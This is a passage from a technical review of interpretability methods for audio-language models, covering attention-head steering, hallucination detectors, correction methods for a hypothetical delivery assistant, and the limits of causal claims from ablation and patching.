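*Inherited Heads* (Das, 2026) tested whether the heads that direct a model to part of a recording are specific to audio. In each recording, six people read aloud in turn for five seconds each, and the model has to describe what one of them talks about. Qwen2-Audio, Ultravox and SALMONN, another open model, described the right speaker in only 6 to 16 per cent of trials, below the 16.7 per cent expected from guessing. They often described the wrong speaker or gave a description that an automatic judge could not match to any of the six transcripts.

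Das then edited the attention of 100 heads, under a tenth of each model's total. A head computes a raw score for each position and converts these scores into attention weights. The edit adds a constant to the raw scores for the target speaker's audio tokens and subtracts it from the scores for the other five speakers' tokens. Because the conversion is exponential, adding 5 multiplies a position's weight relative to unedited positions by about 148. In 90.7 to 99.0 per cent of trials, the edited models described whichever speaker Das chose.

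To choose heads without audio, Das gave text models a written version of the task, with six transcribed passages and a question about one of them. Das compared Ultravox and SALMONN with their own text backbones, and Qwen2-Audio with a text model from the same family. Das ranked each text model's heads, took the top 100, and edited the heads with the same layer and head numbers in the corresponding audio model.

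| | Qwen2-Audio | Ultravox | SALMONN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right speaker, heads chosen on audio | 98.3% | 99.0% | 90.7% |
| Right speaker, heads chosen on text alone | 95.0% | 85.0% | 80.8% |
| Right speaker, one random set of 100 heads | 12.5% | 45.0% | 15.0% |
| Heads on both the audio and text lists | 66 | 71 | 74 |

The two lists would share about 20 to 25 heads by chance. The obvious interpretation is that language models already have heads that find the passage a question is about, and that these heads do the same when the passage is speech.

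In Qwen2-Audio, the 66 shared heads worked almost as well as the full hundred on the audio list, at 97.5 per cent, but 66 heads drawn at random from the same hundred averaged 93.6 per cent. In SALMONN, the random selections did better than the shared heads. Almost any two thirds of the list seems to be enough, so these results don't establish that the shared heads matter more than the others.

These results cast doubt on the label "audio specialist" for a head tested only on audio. Das did not test the 20 heads that Glazer and colleagues found, so those may be more specialised. But a high audio share shows only where a head attends when the prompt contains audio. If the same head also retrieves written passages, switching it off in the delivery assistant could weaken the influence of both the case notes and the caller's words. A firm that saw the reply change could not conclude that it had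 removed only the audio's influence.

The edit is also imprecise. When the constant was 5 in Ultravox, Das found that only 17 per cent of the extra attention came from the other five speakers. Another 42 per cent came from the text of the prompt, and 41 per cent from the first position in the sequence, where attention tends to collect when it isn't needed elsewhere. The experiment shows what a model can be made to do through these heads, which may differ from what the heads do in an ordinary call. Das also ran the audio models at reduced numerical precision, which could have changed the rankings.

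### Attention mass and selectivity

A head can attend to a passage because the question is about it, or attend to all the audio regardless of the question. Suppose head A always gives 60 per cent of its attention to the recording, with 10 per cent going to each of six speakers. Head B gives the recording only 6 per cent, but 5 of those 6 percentage points go to whichever speaker the question is about.

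Das calls the attention on the relevant speaker a head's mass, and the fraction of its audio attention that goes to that speaker its selectivity. If $w_{qj}$ is the attention on speaker $j$ when the question is about speaker $q$, then

$$\text{mass} = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{q=1}^{6} w_{qq}, \qquad \text{selectivity} = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{q=1}^{6} \frac{w_{qq}}{\sum_{j} w_{qj}}$$

Head A has a mass of 0.10 and a selectivity of 0.17, which is no better than a head that ignored the question would score. Head B has half the mass, 0.05, but a selectivity of 0.83. Ranking the heads by mass would put A first, although only B distinguishes between the speakers.

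The choice matters a lot in some models and much less in others. The heads chosen on audio in the earlier table were those with the highest selectivity.

| | Qwen2-Audio | SALMONN | Ultravox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads in the top 100 by both measures | 69 | 37 | 4 |
| Right speaker, top 100 by selectivity | 98.3% | 90.7% | 99.0% |
| Right speaker, top 100 by mass | 64.7% | 80.7% | 1.7% |

When Das edited the heads with the most mass in Ultravox, 69.7 per cent of descriptions could not be matched to any speaker, compared with 40.0 per cent without edits. The position of those heads may partly explain the increase. They lie at about layer 6 on average, while the selective heads lie at about layer 23. Das did not test random heads from the early layers, so disturbing any heads there could cause the same failure.

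Most attention to audio may depend more on the sound than on the question. Park, Li and Qiu (2026), in *Audio Token Attention Is Predictable Before the Language Model Runs*, asked a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Omni different questions about the same spoken passage. For each question, they identified the quarter of audio tokens that received the most attention from the end of the prompt. Any two of these sets shared roughly 83% of their tokens, compared with about 25% for random sets. In 11 of 13 models, they could also use the encoder's output alone to predict fairly well which tokens would receive the most attention from the other audio positions. The two exceptions were Qwen-Audio models, so this may not hold for the model in which Glazer and colleagues found their heads.

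Their method checks whether a head's share of attention to the recording correlates with correct answers, rather than ranking heads by mass alone. It would therefore pass over head A, whose share never changes. But it might also miss head B, because the share counts attention to the whole recording, and B's is always 6 per cent.

### How much random heads vary

In Ultravox, 29 of the hundred heads chosen using audio were not on the text list. When Das edited only those 29, the model described the right speaker in 38.3 per cent of trials. For comparison, Das drew five random sets of 29 heads, each with the same number of heads in each layer as the original set. They scored 0.8, 15.8, 32.5, 38.3 and 65.0 per cent. Comparison with a single random set could therefore have suggested either that the chosen heads had a large effect, if that set scored 0.8, or that they were worse than random, if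 it scored 65.0.

The variation was smaller in Qwen2-Audio, where five sets of 34 heads all scored between 13.3 and 15.8 per cent. Das could not explain the difference between the models, so a researcher cannot assume that one random set of heads is typical. Testing more questions with the same set does not help, because most of the uncertainty comes from which heads the researcher drew.

If the chosen heads are no better than random ones, they will still beat all of $n$ random sets with probability $1/(n+1)$. This probability is one half with one set, a quarter with three, and 5 per cent with 19. Fewer sets are enough when the effect is much larger than the variation among random sets. For example, in Qwen2-Audio the shared heads scored 97.5 per cent, and the best of five random sets from the same layers scored 23.3 per cent. Glazer and colleagues found an advantage of only a few points,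 and they do not state how many random sets they used for each figure.

### Whether attention explains an answer

Well before audio-language models became common, researchers argued about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace studied text classifiers that used a simple form of attention. They found that the weights often agreed poorly with other measures of which words mattered. They could also often find very different weights that barely changed the prediction, which suggests that the original weights weren't the reason for it.

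Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that Jain and Wallace had built the alternative weights separately for each example, without showing that a trained model would produce them. They also argued that an explanation can be useful even when another is possible, and proposed tests to find out when attention weights are informative.

Jain and Wallace's objection applies to the listening score on its own, because the score infers what the model relied on from attention weights. A weight can also mislead because it doesn't reflect the size of the vector it applies to. A head may give 90 per cent of its attention to a position whose vector is close to zero and take almost nothing from it. When Das allowed for the size of the vectors in Ultravox, the heads with the most mass improved from 1.7 to at most 20.3 per cent, still far below the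 selective heads. Interventions are stronger evidence than either kind of ranking.

Woo, Jeong and Chung (2026), in *When Sounds Turn Heads*, asked five models when a particular sound occurs in a recording. In each model, they selected the eight heads whose attention shifted most when the question switched from one sound to another. They then moved a sound to a different time in the recording, and the heads' attention followed it. This rules out the possibility that the heads attend to a fixed position, which Das had not been able to rule out for audio.

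When Woo and colleagues blocked these heads from attending to the sound, the models' preference for the correct time weakened more than when they blocked random heads. But in Qwen2.5-Omni the difference was no longer significant once the random heads lost the same amount of attention. They also switched the heads off in three models. In 10 of 11 comparisons, this made the times the models gave less accurate than switching off random heads did, and the difference was significant in seven.

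The heads often contained more accurate timing information than the models' answers. Woo and colleagues measured accuracy as the overlap between the predicted and true intervals divided by the total time the two cover, so an answer of 5 to 7 seconds for a sound at 4 to 6 seconds scores 0.33. On recordings made in homes, using the heads to choose among possible answers raised Qwen2-Audio's average score from 0.066 to 0.480, while using random heads raised it to 0.278. For Qwen2.5-Omni, the heads raised the average from 0.359 to 0.533, and random heads raised it to 0.452, about half of the improvement. The method relies on the model to decide whether a sound is present, so it cannot locate a sound that the model reports as absent.

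Heads can also determine which task a model performs. In *AHAMask*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a mask, with one value per head, that switches off some of the language model's heads. With the right mask and no instruction, a model performed a particular audio task about as well as, or better than, it did with an instruction. Guo and colleagues conclude that the heads form "functional pathways". However, the masks were trained to make the model perform the task, so they do not show that the same heads are responsible when it follows a written instruction.

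### A checklist for claims about audio heads

Before accepting a vendor's claim that certain heads use audio, an auditor should ask for the following.

1. **A matching baseline.** The vendor should score the unmodified model itself, with the same checkpoint, questions and scoring method as the modified one.
2. **Separate data.** The recordings used to choose the heads should not appear in the test, and the vendor should say where both sets came from.
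3. **Attention that follows the question and the sound.** With the recording fixed, a head's attention should move when the question does. With the question fixed, it should move when the relevant sound does.
4. **An effect on answers.** Blocking the heads from the relevant part of the recording should make answers worse when they depend on it. For the delivery assistant, the test calls should include some where "four" replaces "three", so that the auditor can see whether the reply still tracks the caller's number.
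5. **A test on text.** If blocking the same heads from a written passage makes answers about that passage worse too, the heads may well use audio, but the vendor should not call them audio specialists.
6. **At least 19 random sets for a small effect.** Each should have the same number of heads in every layer and a similar amount of attention on the audio. The vendor should report every result, not just the average.
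7. **A wrong-recording control for steering.** Steering with a vector from an unrelated clip should help much less than steering with the vector from the clip in question.

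## Monitoring and correcting audio use in a deployed system

Suppose tests show that the delivery firm's assistant sometimes uses the number in the case notes when the caller has given a different one. The firm can use software to warn staff about doubtful answers, change how the model combines sound and text, or move to a system whose intermediate steps people can read. The choice depends on how often the error occurs, what access the firm has to the model, and how long callers will wait.

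### Warnings from a speech recogniser's activations

In *Beyond Transcription*, Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2026) tested whether activations in Whisper large-v3 could be used to detect inaccurate transcripts. They trained a probe to distinguish transcripts with no errors from those with the highest word error rates, using activations at the position where Whisper ends its text. The probe classified 93.4 per cent of test transcripts correctly on audiobook readings and 88.1 per cent on recordings by volunteers. For Qwen2-Audio, the figures were 70.2 and 83.6 per cent.

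The test used only perfect and terrible transcripts. A hospital mostly needs to find one wrong drug name in an otherwise good transcript, which is probably harder. The accuracy figure also combines missed errors with false alarms, so it does not show how many good transcripts the probe would flag. The probe may also be partly detecting poor recordings rather than bad transcripts, since another probe in the study could tell clean from noisy speech 90.0 per cent of the time. To rule this out, the hospital could test the probe on good and bad transcripts of recordings with similar sound quality.

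Another probe separated speech from other sounds, including sounds for which Whisper had written coherent words. It made no errors in layers 10 to 28 of the part of Whisper that writes the text. A hospital could use such a probe to flag text that came from music or an empty room. But each test clip was either speech or another sound, and Whisper's invented sentences are also associated with pauses in halting speech, so the hospital would have to test the probe on short segments of real consultations.

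### Warnings about invented sounds

Audio-language models also describe sounds that are not in a recording. In *From Attention to Semantics*, Sun, Lv and colleagues (2026) built a four-step detector for this.

1. The model describes a recording, and its text backbone lists the sounds in the description.
2. For each sound, software finds the three audio positions that received the most attention in each of several middle layers while the model was writing the words for it.
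3. The software compares the activations at those positions with a bank of activations from written captions, and retrieves the closest captions.
4. A position supports the sound if one of its captions mentions the same sound, or a broader or narrower category. The software flags sounds with too little support.

In one example, Audio Flamingo 3 reported a bleating goat in a recording of people talking near running water. Measuring how much the model attended to the audio would not have exposed the error, because it attended about equally when naming real and invented sounds. But the captions closest to the attended positions did not suggest a goat.

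The table shows results for two collections of everyday sounds. The false-alarm rates follow from the paper's other figures.

| Model and collection | Named sounds that were invented | Invented sounds flagged | Real sounds flagged (false alarms) | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3, AudioSet | 38.7% | 65.7% | 6.5% | 86.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, AudioSet | 31.1% | 62.3% | 18.8% | 59.8% |
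| Step-Audio 2 mini, AudioSet | 23.8% | 72.9% | 29.9% | 43.3% |
| Audio Flamingo 3, DCASE2019 | 2.7% | 47.4% | 0.4% | 75.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, DCASE2019 | 13.4% | 51.5% | 8.2% | 49.5% |
| Step-Audio 2 mini, DCASE2019 | 9.0% | 51.8% | 4.0% | 55.8% |

These rates may be optimistic because, as the researchers acknowledge, they selected the test clips after looking at the outcomes. The detector also needs separate settings for each model and dataset. On AudioSet, for example, a sound needed 4 supporting positions in Qwen2.5-Omni and 13 in Step-Audio 2 mini.

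The software can also try to correct the description by silencing the parts of the recording that led the model to report a flagged sound, then running the model again. In the goat example, this removed the goat from the description but also the water, so the full method does not silence the parts that matter most to well-supported sounds. On AudioSet, it cut the share of invented sounds in Audio Flamingo 3's descriptions from 22.7 to 14.9 per cent, and the descriptions covered slightly more of the real sounds. For Step-Audio 2 mini, the share barely fell, from 19.7 to 19.4 per cent, and the descriptions covered fewer of the real sounds.

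### How many alerts a rare error produces

Suppose a hospital's AI scribe transcribes 10,000 segments of speech a week and invents a sentence in 1 per cent of them, about the rate that Koenecke and colleagues found in speech from AphasiaBank. If a detector catches 90 per cent of these errors and wrongly flags 5 per cent of good segments, it flags 90 of the 100 bad segments and 495 of the 9,900 good ones. Staff receive 585 alerts, of which about 15 per cent are correct, and the detector misses 10 errors.

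In general, if $p$ is the share of segments with an error, $s$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are correct is

$$\frac{s\,p}{s\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

If checking an alert against the recording takes 30 seconds, checking 585 alerts a week takes nearly five hours. A hospital could spare that time, but clinicians who find more than five false alerts for every real one may start to dismiss them all. For half the alerts to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.9 per cent.

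By the same formula, the share of alerts that are correct depends on how often the model makes errors, so a vendor's figure for correct alerts means little without the error rate in its test. For Audio Flamingo 3 on AudioSet, 86.5 per cent of alerts were correct, but 38.7 per cent of the sounds the model named were invented. If only 1 per cent had been invented, only 9 per cent of alerts would have been correct at the same detection and false-alarm rates. A hospital can reduce the work of checking alerts by limiting them to sentences that mention drugs, doses or diagnoses, and by attaching the audio to each one.

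### Mixing a run with the notes and a run without them

Gao and colleagues, who found that false text often reverses an answer the model would otherwise get right, turned their comparison into a correction. The model processes each question twice, with and without the disputed text. If the two answers agree, nothing changes. If they differ, the software moves the scores towards those of the run without the text:

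$$z = z_J + \alpha\,(z_A - z_J), \qquad \alpha = \min(1,\ \lambda R)$$

Here $z_J$ are the scores with the text and $z_A$ are the scores without it. $R$ is between 0 and 1 and increases with the top answer's lead in the run without the text, so that run has little influence when it is uncertain. The operator sets the strength $\lambda$.

Suppose the delivery assistant gives "three" a probability of 0.8 without the case notes and 0.1 with them, and "five" is the only alternative. The run without the notes is confident enough for $R$ to be 1. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the probability of "three" rises to 0.4, which is still lower than that of "five". With $\lambda = 1$, it returns to 0.8. In this example, "three" is more likely than "five" only if $\alpha$ is above 0.61.

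Gao and colleagues measured how much the method raises accuracy when the text is false, given a limit, called a faithfulness budget, on how much it may lower accuracy when the text is correct. Averaged over budgets from 0 to 5 percentage points, the gain was about 33 points, 17.8 more than with the best rival method. The rival methods compare the normal run with one in which the recording is missing or distorted. The gain was about 62 points for speech with a wrong transcript but only 5 for emotion, because the models often misjudge emotion even without false text.

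For spoken words, always leaving out the transcript was simpler than mixing the runs with and without it, and worked better. In three models, leaving it out raised accuracy by 57.5 to 63.5 points when the transcript conflicted with the audio, and lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 1 point when the transcript was accurate. Mixing the runs raised accuracy by 42 to 54 points on conflicts and lowered it by 0.5 points with accurate transcripts. To find out what a caller said, the delivery firm should therefore first try asking the model without the notes. Mixing is more useful where the text helps the model interpret the sound. On coughs, sighs and similar sounds, always leaving out the text lowered Voxtral Small's accuracy by 45 points when the text was accurate.

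The second run raised the time per question from 0.15 to 0.28 seconds in a test on Qwen2-Audio. The method needs the scores of possible answers but no internal activations. Using a single setting with $\lambda = 0.5$ for all models and tasks kept 91.2 per cent of the gain from separate tuning when the budget went up to 10 points.

### Strengthening the audio inside the model

Cho and colleagues tried to strengthen the audio with back-patching, which also takes two runs. In the first run, they saved the states at the audio positions in a late layer. In the second, they wrote these states into an earlier layer at the same positions, and the model continued from there. The late states are closer to the model's representation of text. In Qwen2-Audio, the procedure also made the audio vectors longer and increased the attention they received.

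Across two models, eight languages and four kinds of disputed detail, the share of answers that followed the audio rose from 0.35 to 0.46. More random answering could also produce this increase, because random choices between two options would follow the audio half the time. However, Qwen2-Audio's accuracy stayed at about 0.92 when speech and text agreed, which is evidence against that explanation. In an English test of Qwen3-Omni, the share rose by 0.16, to 0.64, which is higher than random answering would produce.

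Most of the recordings used synthetic voices. With natural speech, the gain was 0.13 for Qwen2-Audio and 0.02 for Ultravox. The best pair of layers also depends on the model, the language and the kind of detail. Cho and colleagues chose each pair using 50 examples. When they used one pair for every test of Qwen2-Audio, the average gain was 0.06, but the share that followed the audio for numbers in English fell by 0.16, to 0.22. If the delivery firm copied that setting, its assistant might follow callers' numbers less often than before.

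### Weakening audio that a task does not need

Other errors call for reducing the influence of sound. In *Selective Listening*, Sun and colleagues describe a gate designed to make answers to written questions less sensitive to irrelevant sound. The gate multiplies the output of one late layer in the audio encoder by 0.25, or by 0.10 in Phi-4-Multimodal. It leaves the output unchanged if the instruction explicitly asks the model to use the audio.

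With environmental sounds, the gate reduced the share of MMLU questions on which an answer changed between right and wrong from 11.80 to 9.16 per cent in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. The effect was smaller in Phi-4-Multimodal (29.38 to 28.04 per cent) and Voxtral Mini (27.44 to 26.26 per cent). The rate fell in all 16 combinations of model, benchmark and sound, but in four of them the drop was small enough that it could be due to chance. Taking the most common of eight answers reduced the changes further, but took seven to nine times as long as a normal run, compared with 0.89 to 1.06 times for the gate.

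The gate did not affect speech recognition because, by design, it leaves the audio at full strength when the instruction is to transcribe. When the researchers weakened the audio regardless of the instruction, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's word error rate rose from 17.74 to 98.60 per cent. The method therefore depends on recognising which instructions need the sound. The gate uses explicit cues, and in one test it got all 40 explicit audio requests right. But a phone assistant's instruction may just be "help the customer", which has no such cue, so the gate could weaken the caller's voice. The gate suits an assistant that answers staff's typed questions while a line is open, but it could do serious harm on customer calls.

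### When the audio is the wrong evidence

Mixing and back-patching both make the model follow the recording more often. In their conflict tests, Gao and colleagues always counted the recording as right, while Cho and colleagues measured only which source the model followed, so neither study shows what happens when a caller is mistaken.

Suppose 1,000 callers all state the correct number of boxes. The case notes are wrong in 2 per cent of calls, and the model misrecognises the number in 5 per cent. An assistant that always follows the audio makes 50 errors, and one that always follows the notes makes 20. If the two rates were swapped, following the audio would produce 20 errors and following the notes would produce 50. The firm therefore needs both rates before it decides whether to make the model rely more on the audio or on the notes. Gao and colleagues' confidence measure offers limited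 protection, because a model can be confident that it recognised "free" when the caller said "three".

The firm could instead run the question once with only the recording and compare the answer with the notes. If they differ, the assistant would ask the caller, "Our record shows five boxes. Did you want three?" In the first scenario, this adds a question to about 69 calls in 1,000 and catches nearly every error, including cases where a caller forgot a second order. The firm would need no access to the model's internals.

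### Building a system that people can inspect

A cascade makes such comparisons easier, because staff can read the transcript that the text model received. But a speech recogniser can replace an unexpected word with a more plausible one that sounds similar. Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues wrote 700 sentences that each contained such an unexpected word, for example "white lice" where a listener would expect "white rice". Whisper transcribed the plausible word instead in 153 cases and Qwen2-Audio in 251. Staff would find such errors only by playing the recording.

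A cascade also loses everything except the words. *Listen-to-Reason* (Mousavi, Ravanelli and Subakan, 2026) adds some of this information back in readable form. It splits a recording into short chunks, and small classifiers assign each chunk to entries, or nodes, in a tree of 39 attributes such as a speaker's emotion or the source of a sound. A text model then receives the transcript and a list of labels such as "female voice" and "dog (bark)", but not the recording.

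The table compares accuracy on four benchmarks. The systems in the first three columns all use Qwen2.5-7B as their text model, and the second is in effect a cascade.

| Benchmark | Question only | With transcript | With transcript and nodes | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, direct audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAKURA | 32.6% | 51.8% | 80.1% | 73.3% |
| MMAU | 50.2% | 60.1% | 68.3% | 75.1% |
| MMAR | 37.8% | 47.8% | 51.6% | 63.6% |
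| MMAU-Pro | 38.9% | 44.6% | 45.7% | 57.4% |

Listen-to-Reason did best on SAKURA, whose questions concern attributes that the tree covers directly. It trailed the direct model by 6.8 points on MMAU and 12.0 on MMAR. The researchers attribute most of the gap to questions about how many times a sound occurs, the order of events or the structure of a piece of music, none of which the tree can express.

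The nodes affect the answers. On SAKURA questions about a single attribute, replacing the relevant node with a wrong one overturned 78.3 per cent of correct answers, and inserting the correct node repaired 90.9 per cent of wrong ones. The exception was questions about language, where a wrong node overturned only 8.0 per cent of correct answers because the transcript also showed the language. Staff can use these tests to find faults. In one case the system chose "rain" instead of "waterfall" and the text model used that label, so the classifier needed fixing rather than the text model.

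Even when people can read the text model's input, the model may not rely on it. The same model answered half of the MMAU questions correctly from their wording alone. When the researchers gave it the right transcript but nodes from a different recording, its accuracy fell from 80.1 to 40.0 per cent on SAKURA, but only from 51.6 to 46.4 per cent on MMAR, where more questions require several steps of reasoning. The tree adds little for the delivery firm, because the transcript already includes the number of boxes. It could be more useful to a firm that must show which cues its software uses, because that firm could leave out the emotion classifier.

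### Access, delay and updates

Each option needs new tests when the model changes, because an update can move the information that a probe or patch relies on.

| Option | Access | Delay | Work after an update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe for bad transcripts | Activations | Very small, but the alert comes after the transcript | Retrain the probe; measure missed errors and false alarms again |
| Detector of invented sounds | Activations and attention weights | A search after each description, and another run for a repair | Rebuild the caption bank; choose layers and thresholds again |
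| Mixing two runs | Answer scores | 0.28 seconds instead of 0.15 | Retest with false and accurate notes; adjust the strength |
| Back-patching | Ability to change activations | A second run | Search for layers again in each language and task |
| Pathway gate | Ability to change activations | About the same as a normal run | Choose the layer and strength again; test instructions that need the sound |
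| Cascade | Transcript and prompt | Transcription before each answer | Test the changed part, then the whole system |
| Listen-to-Reason | Its separate parts | 0.57 seconds, compared with 0.12 for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | New encoder: retrain its classifiers; new text model: retest only |

A firm that rents a model through a vendor's interface can normally use only the cascade, the confirmation question and, if the vendor returns answer scores, mixing. The firm may not know when the vendor updates the model, so it should repeat its tests on a schedule.

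The test calls should include some where the caller is right and the notes are wrong, some where the reverse is true, and some where they agree. To test a detector, the firm also needs many recordings without errors. If 300 of these produce no alerts, the firm can be 95 per cent confident that the false-alarm rate is below 1 per cent, provided the recordings resemble its real calls.

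## What an audit of internals can and cannot support

A delivery firm can have its assistant read the order back to the caller without knowing why the assistant answered "five", but it needs an explanation when it asks a vendor for a repair or tells a customer what went wrong. If an auditor writes that the model "uses" the caller's words, this could mean only that the reply changes with the recording, or it could be a claim about how the model works out its reply.

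### Six claims, from modest to ambitious

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. "The answer changes with the audio" | Different recordings with the same text change the reply more often than repeated runs of one recording do | Which part of the sound matters |
| 2. "The answer follows the number the caller says" | Recordings that differ only in the number, and replies that change to match | How the number reaches the reply |
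| 3. "The model's activations contain the number" | A probe that works on new speakers and fails on silence | Whether the model uses the number |
| 4. "These components affect the answer" | Interventions on them change more replies than matched random controls do | Whether the model normally relies on them |
| 5. "In this call, the notes overrode the caller's number" | Reruns of the stored call with one change at a time, and tests of other explanations | Whether other calls fail in the same way |
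| 6. "The model reasons from the audio in this way" | An account that predicts replies to new calls, including wrong ones, better than rival accounts do | Whether an untested account would do as well |

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort claims about models into three levels taken from the computer scientist Judea Pearl: what goes together, what happens when someone changes something, and what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence for one level does not establish a claim at the next. They note that researchers often claim more than their level of evidence supports, for instance when they ablate a circuit, see the behaviour change on their test prompts, and call the circuit the key to that behaviour.

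Deeper access does not always bring stronger evidence. A probe requires the model's weights, but on its own it shows only that an activation correlates with a spoken word. Replacing "three" with "four" in the recording requires no access to the internals, and it shows that the word affects the reply. Claim 5 concerns a single past event, which is normally hard to test, but an auditor with the weights, the stored input and the original settings can rerun the same call with one thing changed. Even so, the change may correct the reply without undoing what originally went wrong.

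### A patch that works by an unused route

Some patching methods copy only one direction in a component's activations, meaning one weighted combination of its units. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that such a patch can change the output as if it had replaced the information the model uses, even when it has not.

Their smallest example is a network that copies a number from input to output through three hidden units. For an input $x$, the units hold $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is $0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3$. Only the third unit carries the number to the output, because the first is not connected to the output and the second is always zero despite its connection.

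Suppose the input is 5, and an investigator patches in the activations for an input of 3, but only along the direction that combines the first two units equally. The result is

$$(5,\,0,\,5) \;\to\; (4,\,-1,\,5), \qquad y = 0\cdot 4 + 2\cdot(-1) + 1\cdot 5 = 3$$

The output changes from 5 to 3, even though the third unit, which stores the number, still holds 5. The patch used the difference in the first unit to push the second unit to a value it never has in normal operation. An investigator might wrongly conclude from the changed output that the first two units store the number.

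Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. They used sentences in which Mary and John go to a shop and John gives milk to someone, which the model should complete with "Mary". Patching one direction in the MLP of layer 8 cut the model's preference for the right name by 46.7 per cent. But patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened that preference, and removing the part of the direction with no connection to the output reduced the direction's effect to 13.5 per cent. A direction in the residual stream passed the same check, as its effect fell only from 140.7 to 127.5 per cent.

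An auditor can run both checks on any direction that a vendor claims to have found. The risk is highest when software has searched for the direction with the largest effect. It is lower for experiments that copied whole states, like those of Gao and colleagues on false descriptions of sounds.

Other researchers have replied that a direction found by such a search can still be useful for predicting and controlling a model. That is a good defence if the delivery firm only wants a repair that works, but it doesn't support any explanation the firm has given a customer of how the assistant lost the number.

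### Many circuits for one behaviour

Two circuits can produce the same output for every input by different steps. For example, a network could compute the rule "exactly one of A and B is true" as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A".

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network on this rule with two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough for them to check every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly. These had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each as a set of logical steps, or about 45,500 explanations in all. They also searched the network for parts that matched two candidate algorithms. Both algorithms had perfect matches, so a standard causal test could not establish which one the network was running.

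Larger networks had more valid explanations, while networks trained on several rules at once had fewer. Language models learn far more tasks than these toy networks, so they may allow fewer rival explanations. Méloux and colleagues accept that their results may not generalize, but argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at scale should show why. They still found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

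The audio circuit that Cho and colleagues found in Qwen2-Audio reproduced most of the behaviour they tested, but another set of components might do so equally well, and no one can check every circuit in an audio-language model. An auditor should therefore repeat the search with different recordings and settings, report how much the resulting circuits overlap, and write "a circuit that reproduces the behaviour" rather than "the circuit".

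### Components that offset a deletion

Ablation can make an important component look unimportant. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) replaced the output of one attention layer in a text model with its output for other prompts. In some cases a later attention layer then contributed more to the answer, partly compensating for the replaced output.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for single attention heads. If a head adds 0.5 to the score of the correct word, and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3. They found self-repair in models of many sizes, but the amount varied greatly from one word to the next and sometimes exceeded the original loss. Perhaps 30 per cent of it came from a step that rescales the residual stream before the model predicts a word.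 Removing a head's output often shortens the residual stream vector, and rescaling then enlarges what remains. Rushing and Nanda doubted that any single mechanism would explain the rest.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, propose one. They asked four text models whether statements were true, and found one or two neurons in each that accounted for just over half of the effect on the answer. Instead of deleting this core signal, they varied its strength $\lambda$ from 1 (normal) through 0 (no difference between true and false statements) to −1 (reversed). They then measured how much each later component $r$ contributed to the right answer:

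$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda$$

Most components followed a straight line, rather than the flat line and then rise expected of a backup that switches on after damage. Of 81 components that the core could influence, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Ahmad and colleagues call these 52 components counterweights because they oppose the core signal even in the undamaged model.

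Suppose a neuron that encodes the caller's "three" adds 3 points to the score for that answer, and a counterweight that responds to the neuron subtracts 1. Silencing the neuron removes both effects, so the score falls by only 2, even though no other component has taken over its role. An auditor who looked only at the ablation would underestimate the neuron's direct contribution.

The straight-line fits predicted most of the variation at strengths the researchers had left out of the fitting, but the components came from a pool selected for words related to truth and falsehood. Rescaling accounted for at most 4.5 per cent of the compensation they checked, far below Rushing and Nanda's estimate for general text, so the mix of causes may depend on the task. Because other components can compensate, a small effect from deleting a head is poor evidence that the head plays no part, and an audio audit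 should instead weaken a component in steps and measure the others as well.

### New inputs and new versions

A model may use different computations to answer similar questions. For example, one caller may say "three boxes" and another "two fewer than the five on my order". Both mean three, but the second requires subtraction, so a circuit found using only calls like the first may not include the subtraction step.

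*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits found on different variants of a task can have little overlap, and that a circuit found on one variant can reproduce the model's behaviour poorly on the others. It proposes grouping examples by how the model processes them, then looking for a circuit in each group. Cirillo and colleagues add that a component that matters for one set of inputs may have almost no effect on another, and that a small change in the cut-off for including components can produce a different circuit.

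An update can make an old probe useless, but some structure can survive a change of weights. Das chose heads in a text model related to Qwen2-Audio and found that the same positions worked in Qwen2-Audio itself. Such a finding can depend heavily on an arbitrary cut-off for how many heads to keep. In Ultravox, on the recordings used to find the heads, Das's top 100 directed the model to the chosen speaker in 98.3 per cent of trials, but the top 50 did so in only 69.2 per cent. After an update, an auditor should retest the whole finding with the original cut-off and recordings, and then with new recordings.

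### The setback for sparse autoencoders

Many researchers hoped that sparse autoencoders would reduce these problems by splitting activations into the concepts a model actually uses. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test of whether this helped in practice to detect harmful requests, including ones disguised with tricks that were not in the detector's training data.

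An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the new tricks. A detector based on a single autoencoder feature could not fit even the training examples. A detector based on about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of request but clearly worse on new ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations also did worse, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded relevant information.

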